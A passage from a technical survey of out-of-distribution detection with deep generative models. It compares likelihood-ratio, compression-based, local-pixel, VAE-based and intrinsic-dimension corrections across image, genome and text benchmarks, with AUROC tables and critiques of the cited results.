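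Suppose an image has 100 pixels and both models give every background pixel a probability of 0.99, so the background terms cancel in the likelihood ratio. The main model gives each semantic pixel 0.6 in a familiar image and 0.3 in an unfamiliar one, while the background model gives it 0.5 in both.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Background pixels | 60 | 90 |
| Semantic pixels | 40 | 10 |
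| Log-likelihood, main model | −21.0 | −12.9 |
| Log-likelihood, background model | −28.3 | −7.8 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | +7.3 | −5.1 |

The unfamiliar image has the higher raw likelihood because more of its pixels are easy to predict. Those pixels contribute nothing to the log-likelihood ratio. Each semantic pixel contributes log(0.6/0.5) = +0.18 in the familiar image and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 in the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image correctly scores higher.

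In practice, the background cancels less cleanly, because the noise also affects how the background model predicts it. If a fifth of the pixels in its training images are random, a background model that has learned this will give an easy pixel a probability of about 0.8. With everything else in the example unchanged, the ratios become +20.1 and +14.1, so the order is still right but the gap has halved. At a probability of 0.6, the ratios are +37.3 and +40.0, and the ranking is reversed again. With too little noise, the background model becomes a copy of the main one and every ratio approaches zero.

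### Results on images and bacterial genomes

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for images and, for DNA, a recurrent network that predicts the next letter. The table gives the average AUROC over ten training runs.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Raw likelihood | Ratio, μ tuned | Ratio, μ and λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
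| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The clothing result fits the explanation well. The raw likelihood of these images correlated at 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels, the kind of statistic the background model should capture.

The bacterial test is the most realistic of the three. A network that identifies bacteria from DNA in a patient's blood will be given DNA from species that nobody has catalogued. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so they divided the genera in their benchmark by date of discovery. Ten genera known before 2011 are treated as familiar, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are used for tuning, and 60 discovered after that are used for testing. Each input is a stretch of 250 DNA letters.

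Raw likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, but its AUROC was still only 0.755. At a threshold that caught 80% of the unfamiliar sequences, it also flagged 47% of the familiar ones, compared with 66% for raw likelihood.

The training genera and the unfamiliar ones are mixed throughout the bacterial family tree, so some unfamiliar genera are very close relatives of training genera. The ratio's AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea*, which is genetically distant from the training genera, but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia*, which is very close to them. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*, although its overall AUROC of 0.695 was lower than the ratio's. The ratio can therefore have a good average AUROC and still barely detect some kinds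 of unfamiliar input that another method would catch.

### Tuning the background model

Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ by measuring the AUROC against a third dataset, separate from the training and test data. For the clothing images they used NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, and for CIFAR-10 they used greyscale versions of its own photographs. The test images therefore don't influence the choice, but the method still needs examples of unfamiliar data, which the engineer may not have.

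For that situation, the paper suggests simulating unfamiliar inputs by replacing 2% of the pixels in familiar images. The table compares how well four settings from one training run detect the letters and the simulated inputs.

| μ | λ | AUROC against letters | AUROC against simulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.984 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.414 | 0.989 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.856 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.857 |

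The two kinds of tuning data lead to opposite settings. The simulated inputs lead to μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.958 on the MNIST digits. The same setting scored 0.414 against letters, which is worse than guessing, so Ren and colleagues seem too optimistic when they conclude from the digits result that the settings are easy to tune. The best setting in the table reaches only 0.798 against letters, so the 0.994 on digits does not carry over to every simple greyscale picture.

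Tuning on simulated data worked better for the genomes, where it selected the same μ and λ as tuning on real unfamiliar genera. But Ren and colleagues had a good basis for mutating 10% of the letters in their simulation, since bacteria in the same family share about 90% of their sequence on average. An engineer rarely has a comparable figure for how much an unfamiliar building differs from a familiar one.

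A version that rescaled the pixel values before they entered PixelCNN++ and also trained for longer gave an AUROC of 0.936 on the digits instead of 0.994. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects to the method's two settings, its extra training, and its requirement that both models capture the background equally well. It proposes replacing the learned background model with a file compressor.

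For a robot, it would be sensible to tune the detector on several kinds of unfamiliar recording, such as fog, glare and a different building, and keep other kinds for the final test. The chosen setting should do tolerably on the worst of the tuning kinds, because an average could easily hide one where the detector scores unfamiliar recordings as less novel than familiar ones.

### When the correction makes detection worse

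The image experiments in the 2019 paper cover only dataset pairs on which raw likelihood fails. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) tested the same correction on variational autoencoders and included pairs on which raw likelihood works.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 |
| FashionMNIST | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.785 |
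| FashionMNIST | Single-colour images | 0.928 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 |

The ratio corrects the scores for the first pair but worsens them for the next two. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, it ranks house numbers as less novel than CIFAR-10 images and detects single-colour images at close to chance, so a gate that uses it could miss a covered lens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder causes this. It compresses each image into a short code, which smooths out the background, whereas the correction relies on differences in how well two models predict individual pixels.

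Subtraction can also hurt for a simpler reason. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtraction widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if the background model gives the unfamiliar ones a higher average likelihood than the familiar ones. If the background model gives the unfamiliar ones a lower average likelihood, subtraction removes some of the separation that raw likelihood had.

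### General images and local pixels as the background

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) replaced the noisy copies with 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad set of small photographs. It trained one model on this general collection and another on the familiar data, then took the difference between their log-likelihoods. This works because density models trained on different data score images very similarly. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the general collection ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. The general model therefore closely estimates the shared part of the log-likelihood, and subtracting it leaves the small difference that is useful for detecting novelty.

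This method has no noise level to tune, and the same general model can serve many familiar datasets. But the two models should have the same architecture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood of a general PixelCNN++ from that of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicts all these images better than Glow does, but its advantage is larger for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, so the subtraction usually made CIFAR-10 images look less familiar than SVHN images.

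With matching Glow models, the ratio also raised the AUROC for detecting LSUN, a collection of scenes and buildings, from 0.693 to 0.892. It helped less with CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size and style as CIFAR-10 but in 100 object classes, raising the AUROC from 0.517 to 0.668. When the models were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on detecting CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was only 0.528. Unlike the ratio on the autoencoder, this one did not worsen detection in the easy direction. For models trained on SVHN, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 rose from 0.983 to 1.000.

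The general collection doesn't have to resemble the familiar data closely, though it helps. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was familiar and three others were unfamiliar. Raw likelihood scored 0.533, and subtracting the model of general photographs raised this to 0.683. A background model trained on all four scan types reached 0.783, but its training included the unfamiliar types, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would detect scans that nobody anticipated.

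Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, need no extra images at all. Their background model trains on the same clean data as the main one, but it predicts each pixel from only a small neighbourhood, up to three pixels away among those that come earlier in the image. It can learn textures and smooth areas but not the shape of a dog or a truck. They consider this better defined than random noise, which they say lacks a principled justification. Average bits per dimension for models trained on CIFAR-10 show what the subtraction leaves:

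| Test images | Full model | Local model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, held-out | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

Using the whole image saves about 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph, about 60 on a CelebA face and hardly any on a house number. The full model has evidently learned larger patterns that help mainly with CIFAR-10. The resulting AUROC for CelebA is 0.949, compared with 0.602 for raw likelihood.

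The size of the neighbourhood still has to be chosen. If it covers the whole image, the local model becomes the full model and the ratio carries no information. For clothing images, the exact size doesn't seem to matter much, as extending the neighbourhood from three pixels to five changed the local model's average by only 0.01 bits per dimension. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100 because it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether the method handles closely related datasets better than the general-image ratio does.

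### Scores from a single variational autoencoder

Since the noise-based ratio worked poorly on variational autoencoders, Xiao and colleagues developed a score called likelihood regret for them. An autoencoder's lower bound L falls short of the true log-likelihood by the error of its encoder q:

$$L(x;q) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)$$

To compute the score, the detector freezes the decoder and adjusts the encoder for a number of steps to fit this one input as well as possible. Call the adjusted encoder q̂. Likelihood regret is the resulting improvement in the bound:

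$$L(x;\hat q) - L(x;q) = \mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(z|x)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat q\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)$$

The log-likelihood cancels, leaving only the original encoder's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. A higher value therefore means a more unfamiliar input, so the sign does not need to change.

The decoder needs to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted it along with the encoder, the AUROC for detecting MNIST with a model trained on clothing images fell from 0.988 to 0.124, because a whole network can adapt to almost any single image. When they adjusted only the encoder, none of their test sets was ranked as less novel than the model's own kind of data. With a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC was 0.974 for single-colour images and 0.994 for random noise, but only 0.714 for faces and 0.691 for LSUN scenes. The computation took just under 0.3 seconds per image, which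 may be too slow for a moving robot.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, avoid the optimisation by using an autoencoder with several layers of codes. The lower layers hold fine detail and the upper ones hold more general content. The score is the ordinary bound minus a second bound, for which the model generates the lowest k layers from the layers above instead of inferring them from the input. The log p(x) term cancels here too. A familiar image scores lower because the model can fill in plausible details from the image's general content.

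In their larger model, trained on CIFAR-10, generating the two lowest layers raised the code length of a familiar photograph from 3.46 to 19.7 bits per dimension, and that of house numbers from 2.35 to 25.1. House numbers start with a shorter code length, but it increases by 22.8 bits per dimension instead of 16.2, so the increase correctly ranks them as more novel.

The published AUROCs are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues report results for the k that worked best on each test dataset. For practical use, they propose computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score differs significantly from those of familiar data. They also expect the method to fail when an unfamiliar input differs only in low-level detail, such as sensor noise.

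The following table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Second model or score | Main model | Raw likelihood | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training data (Ren and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| General images (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Glow | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| General images (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.944 |
| Local pixel model (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh) | PixelCNN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
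| Likelihood regret (Xiao and colleagues) | Autoencoder | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| Regenerated lower layers (Havtorn and colleagues) | Layered autoencoder | below 0.5 | 0.891 |

These figures date from 2019 to 2021 and come from different training runs, so small differences between rows mean little. More recent work gives no reason to expect a better main model to make the correction unnecessary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that gradually replacing a Gaussian density model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix steadily worsened its fit to familiar data but improved its detection of unfamiliar data. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still describe the likelihoods of deep generative models as notoriously unreliable for this task. They look for atypical patterns in the noise vector that a flow computes from the input,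 rather than adding a second model.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned language models

Language models are autoregressive density models of text, so the same ratio applies to them. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), Gangal, Arora and colleagues used it to find requests that a digital assistant was not built to handle. They trained the background model on sentences with randomly replaced words, and tried drawing the replacements uniformly or according to word frequency. They also published about 4,500 out-of-scope requests, written by people who had seen examples of what the assistant could do.

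Engineers who adapt a large language model to a special purpose already have both models they need. The pretrained model has learned from a vast range of text, and the fine-tuned model has had further training on the familiar domain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, subtract the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood from the pretrained model's, which gives a novelty score directly. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

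| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The failure in the first row is largely due to length. Every extra word lowers a text's log-likelihood, and the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. Length lowers the log-likelihood under both models, so most of its effect cancels in the ratio.

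The choice of score can matter more than the size of the model. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran the much smaller models of Gangal and colleagues, the models scored 0.883 on CLINC150, compared with 0.821 for raw likelihood under Llama 2. They also outperformed Llama 2's raw likelihood on the two other collections of assistant requests in the test.

Spam text messages are an exception because the pretrained model is a good background model only for unfamiliar inputs that resemble normal language, and spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.810, lower than the 7-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning the background model on examples of spam raised the smaller model's score to 1.000, but requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar messages look like.

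Short questions are a more serious problem for an assistant. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried to separate mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions using MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio computed on the questions alone had an AUROC of 0.130, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. Computing the ratio on the fine-tuned model's answers instead raised the AUROC to 0.614. For example, MetaMath produced a pointless calculation when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, and that calculation is easier to recognise as out of place than the question. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.387 to 0.888. This check needs the model's answer, so an agent would have to hold that answer back until the score is ready.

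### Training on collected outliers

The methods above subtract an estimate of the shared part after training, whereas outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, changes the main model during training. The engineer collects a broad set of unfamiliar examples, called outliers, and trains the model with a penalty that applies whenever a familiar example's likelihood does not exceed an outlier's by a set margin.

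Schirrmeister and colleagues combined this idea with the ratio. For an outlier x from the general image collection, with p_g for the general model, they add the loss

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{\log p_g(x) - \log p(x)}{T}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter λ sets the weight of the loss, and T scales down the large differences in log-likelihood. The loss is small when the general model gives the outlier a much higher likelihood than the main model does. The table shows the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

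| Unfamiliar set | Score | No outliers | Margin loss | Ratio-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Raw likelihood | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| SVHN | Ratio | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | Raw likelihood | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ratio | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.845 |
| LSUN | Raw likelihood | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| LSUN | Ratio | 0.892 | 0.757 | 0.941 |

With the ratio-based loss, raw likelihood does about as well as the ratio on two of the three sets. A gate could then run only the main model, which halves the computation needed for scoring. The gain on CIFAR-100 is probably due in part to the choice of outliers, since CIFAR-100's images come from the same collection of tiny photographs as the outliers.

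The variety of the outliers seems to matter a lot. When Kirichenko and colleagues used only celebrity faces as outliers, the flow did not learn to reject house numbers, but it did when Schirrmeister and colleagues used varied photographs. For a robot, the equivalent would be footage from many places and conditions, which is easier to collect than examples of every possible failure.

With enough outliers, it is possible to skip density models altogether. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for the features an image network computes at each pixel. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that a feature vector x came from the outliers (O = 1) and not from the familiar data (O = 0). Bayes' rule converts its output into the ratio:

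$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(O=1\mid x)}{P(O=0\mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(O=0)}{P(O=1)}$$

The last factor only corrects for how many examples of each kind the classifier saw in training. Using a classifier avoids estimating either density, but the result depends entirely on the choice of outliers. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier with noisy copies of the training data as the outliers. Its AUROC was 0.455 for clothing against digits and 0.508 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The classifier had learned to recognise noise, which neither the digits nor SVHN's house numbers contain.

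## Subtracting the input's compressed length

A lossless compressor such as PNG can replace a learned background model, and it needs no training or tuning. It stores smooth, repetitive images in fewer bits than busy ones. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses the size of the compressed file to correct the likelihood.

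### Likelihood rises as images get simpler

Serrà and colleagues first tested how an image's simplicity affects its log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They took images of random pixels and replaced every block of pixels with its average colour, keeping the image size at 32 by 32. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, and blocks 32 pixels wide produce a single colour. The log-likelihood rose with each doubling of the block width from 1 to 32, although the images looked no more like CIFAR-10 photographs.

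Averaging also lowers the variance, but another of their test sets suggests that the lower variance is not the main cause. Each image in that set is a single colour drawn at random from the full range, so pixel values vary more across the set than in CIFAR-10 (a variance of 0.083 compared with 0.063, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). These images still had the highest likelihood of all the datasets.

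For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed length was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. Extreme images such as noise and single colours probably strengthen these correlations. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, compressed length and raw likelihood have nearly the same AUROC for SVHN (0.077 and 0.083), but not for traffic signs (0.356 and 0.609). The correction depends on such differences, because identical measures would cancel out.

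The same bias appears with other kinds of data and in newer models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that a density model of brain recordings gave its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments, which a detached electrode might produce. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed that rectified flow, a form of flow matching, is also biased toward simple inputs.

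### A compressor as the background model

Let C(x) be the number of bits in the compressed file and D the number of values in the input. The novelty score is the model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's:

$$S(x) = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{D} - \frac{C(x)}{D}$$

This is a likelihood ratio because every lossless compressor implies a probability model. Different images need different files, and there are only so many short files. If a reader can always tell where one file ends and the next begins, the values 2^(−C(x)) add up to at most 1 over all possible images. They can therefore serve as probabilities, p₀(x) = 2^(−C(x)), and the score becomes

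$$S(x) = \frac{1}{D}\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

The compressor acts as a universal background model that fits every kind of image moderately well. In the following example, the model's figures are the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for Glow, and the compressed lengths are invented. All figures are in bits per dimension.

| Image | Model | Compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey image | 0.59 | 0.05 | +0.54 |
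| House number | 2.39 | 2.90 | −0.51 |
| Familiar photograph | 3.46 | 4.40 | −0.94 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.05 | +7.72 |

The grey image is the most familiar of the four by raw likelihood, but the photograph is the most familiar by S, because the model has learned regularities in photographs that the compressor doesn't capture. The compressor uses fewer bits than the model for random pixels, since it can store them at about 8 bits each.

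Serrà and colleagues suggest that a detector could flag every input with S above zero, meaning the compressor encodes the input in fewer bits than the model does. This rule assumes the two models are equally likely beforehand, but even prior odds of 1,000 to 1 would shift S by only 0.003 for an image with 3,072 values. The quality of the compressor matters much more. In the example, the house number has a negative score and would not be flagged, because a trained network can encode images more compactly than a general-purpose compressor, even images that were not in its training data. A threshold based on held-out familiar images could still flag the house number.

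The log-likelihood and the compressed length need to be in the same units. Many codebases compute log-likelihoods with natural logarithms, and subtracting a length in bits from those gives the compressor a weight of 1.44 instead of 1, which changes the ranking. Leaving out the offset for pixel scaling doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a threshold of zero meaningless.

### Results for models trained on CIFAR-10

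The table gives the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues obtained with FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors they tried.

| Unfamiliar set | Glow, raw | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
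| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, held-out | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The score corrects the ranking of house numbers and single-colour images without any tuning. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs. With PixelCNN++, the score barely distinguishes CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, and it detects TinyImageNet less well than raw likelihood does. Both sets share some animal and vehicle classes with CIFAR-10, so they are partly familiar to the model.

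The last row shows a problem with the others. These AUROCs compare each set with the model's training images. Glow's score tends to rank even held-out CIFAR-10 images as more novel than the training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. Some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects that the images are new to the model, rather than that they come from a different source.

This also biases any threshold set on training images. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.618 would mean the held-out scores are 0.42 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of training images would then flag about 11% of held-out familiar images.

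The paper also reports that larger Glow models give better scores, with the AUROC for SVHN rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of layers doubles. This comparison probably mixes two compressors by mistake. The paper labels the results for all three model sizes as PNG results, but those for the largest model are identical to that model's FLIF results elsewhere in the paper. Elsewhere, the paper gives the largest model's PNG result for SVHN as 0.787, so the apparent gain seems to come from the compressor.

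### Choosing a compressor

The compressor must be lossless, because a lossy one can save bits by discarding detail. Beyond that, the best choice depends on the unfamiliar data. These are AUROCs for Glow:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
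| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

FLIF is the safest of the three, while JPEG2000 has the best result on two pairs and performs at chance on another. Serrà and colleagues also tried several compressors on each image and used the shortest file. This made little difference because FLIF almost always produced the shortest file, but they recommend the approach when no compressor is clearly best. They also exclude file headers from the compressed length, which matters for small images.

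The compressor should receive the same pixels as the density model, and familiar and unfamiliar images should go through the same processing. Enlarging a small image makes it blurry and therefore easier to compress. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. A change in a robot's camera resolution could produce a similar artefact.

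### Inputs more complex than the training data

Subtraction can overcorrect when unfamiliar images are more complex than familiar ones. Suppose the model uses 0.6 more bits per dimension to encode an unfamiliar, cluttered scene than a familiar one, and the compressor uses 0.9 more. Raw likelihood would correctly rank the cluttered scene as more novel, but its S is 0.3 lower, so S ranks it as more familiar.

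Later papers tested the score on such cases, using different compressors and density models. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) used JPEG2000. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) took the shortest output of several compressors. Kim used PNG, as did Bomatter and colleagues, whose density models included a flow-matching model. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

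| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Osada and colleagues | Kamkari and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.941 | 0.835 | 0.782 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.528 | 0.479 | 0.615 | 0.625 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.771 | 0.729 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.224 | 0.574 |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | – | 0.077 | 0.800 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | – | 0.945 | – | 0.341 |

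Subtraction improves the detection of SVHN by models trained on CIFAR-10 in every test, although mostly to an AUROC below the original 0.950. But it can ruin a detector that already worked, since raw likelihood detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.98 or more for models trained on SVHN in the last three papers. The results also conflict. With JPEG2000 and a model trained on CIFAR-10, Osada and colleagues measured 0.360 for TinyImageNet, whereas the original paper reports 0.875 for Glow. An engineer therefore has to test the specific model and compressor together, and should include some inputs that are more visually complex than the training data.

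Kamkari and colleagues varied the weight given to the compressed length and found that values that help with simple unfamiliar images hurt with complex ones, so a smaller weight does not solve the problem. Their figures in the table already use the best weight.

### Data without a good compressor

Serrà and colleagues expect suitable lossless compressors to exist for audio and text. Finding one is harder for other data, such as a robot's joint angles and motor currents. Thirty readings stored as 32-bit numbers take up only 120 bytes, so a general-purpose compressor's fixed overhead and the random last digits of each reading can easily hide any regularity.

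Such data may not need the correction, since raw likelihood rarely fails on short tables of numbers. Kim and colleagues also tested raw likelihood on features that pretrained networks had computed from images and text. A simple flow trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.953 on a CIFAR-10 task and 0.910 on photographs of industrial parts, both the best of seven deep detectors. On features of film reviews it scored 0.501, but none of the other six scored above 0.540. For robot states or learned features, it makes sense to start with raw likelihood and add a correction only if the checks show a reversed ranking.

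### Pairing likelihood with local intrinsic dimension

A density model can also provide its own measure of an input's complexity, the local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which data can vary around the input. A handwritten 1 might vary mainly in its tilt, while an 8 can also vary in the relative size of its loops.

Kamkari and colleagues use this measure to explain a puzzle: flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign high density to house numbers but never generate any. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is a flat disc, with width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle, with width σ in one direction and ε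 in the other two. If the needle has a small share δ of the probability, the densities at the two centres have the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{disc})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the needle's centre is about ten times as dense as the disc's, yet only 1% of samples come from the needle. The needle's low dimension distinguishes it from the disc.

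To estimate the dimension with a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. The singular values of this matrix measure how far the map stretches noise in each direction, and the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that the average estimated dimension over 80 training images matches a standard estimate based on neighbouring training images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this calibration gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for a fixed cutoff.

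The detector then flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. The table shows results for a flow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Raw likelihood | Dimension alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | – | 0.655 |
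| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | – | 0.562 |

The combination avoids the overcorrection seen with compressed length, but the evaluation favours it. Many settings of the two thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the one with the highest detection rate, which can't be identified without knowing which images are unfamiliar. One of those settings ignores dimension and another ignores likelihood, so the combined result cannot be much worse than either measure alone. An engineer with only familiar data must fix both thresholds in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% false alarms for each. Even with this advantage, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 remains close to chance.

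Computing the dimension can also be slow. Bomatter and colleagues consider the full derivative matrix too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching models. The method Kamkari and colleagues use for diffusion models needs more network evaluations than the image has values, or over 3,072 for a small colour image.

A faster estimate comes from Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*. It measures how quickly the density at x falls as Gaussian noise blurs the data. Noise spreads a thin needle into more empty directions than a disc, so the density at the needle falls faster. If ρ is the density after adding noise with standard deviation e^r, then for small amounts of noise

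$$\log \rho(x, r) \approx r\,(\text{dimension at } x - D) + \text{constant}$$

A diffusion model is already trained at many noise levels, so its network can supply the slope directly. The resulting estimates depend on the network's architecture, but they track PNG length more consistently than competing estimates do. The method is fast enough to use with Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, so it could plausibly replace a compressor.

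### Treating complexity as a separate variable

Osada and colleagues still use a compressor but do not subtract the compressed length. They observed that flows map simple images closer to the centre of the latent Gaussian, where the density is high. This affects the latent term even in flows with a constant volume term. A busy unfamiliar image and a simple one can therefore deviate from familiar images in different ways, which a single score obtained by subtraction may hide.

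Their detector records the JPEG2000 length per dimension and the latent term of the log-likelihood for every training image. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs and flags a new image if its pair has a low density under the mixture. This can catch an image whose likelihood is ordinary for CIFAR-10 but unusual for its complexity. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.915 for SVHN, 0.832 for CelebA and 0.886 for TinyImageNet. With ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, all three AUROCs exceeded 0.93, and the one for CelebA was 0.999.

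Kim could not reproduce the CelebA result. Kim also used ResFlow, but with PNG as the compressor, and got an AUROC of 0.892 for SVHN but only 0.405 for CelebA, which is worse than guessing. Osada and colleagues' comparison with PixelCNN++ also looks unreliable. They report an AUROC of 1.000 for raw likelihood on single-colour images, but Serrà and colleagues measured 0.006, so the sign of that baseline is probably reversed. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only differences between datasets, not the harder task of finding new kinds of object in otherwise similar images.

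### Adding noise to raise the entropy

The entropic method of Kim adds noise to the input, which raises its entropy, instead of correcting the score. When Kim added noise only to SVHN images, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels. A detector cannot do this in practice because it doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so the method uses similarity as a guide:

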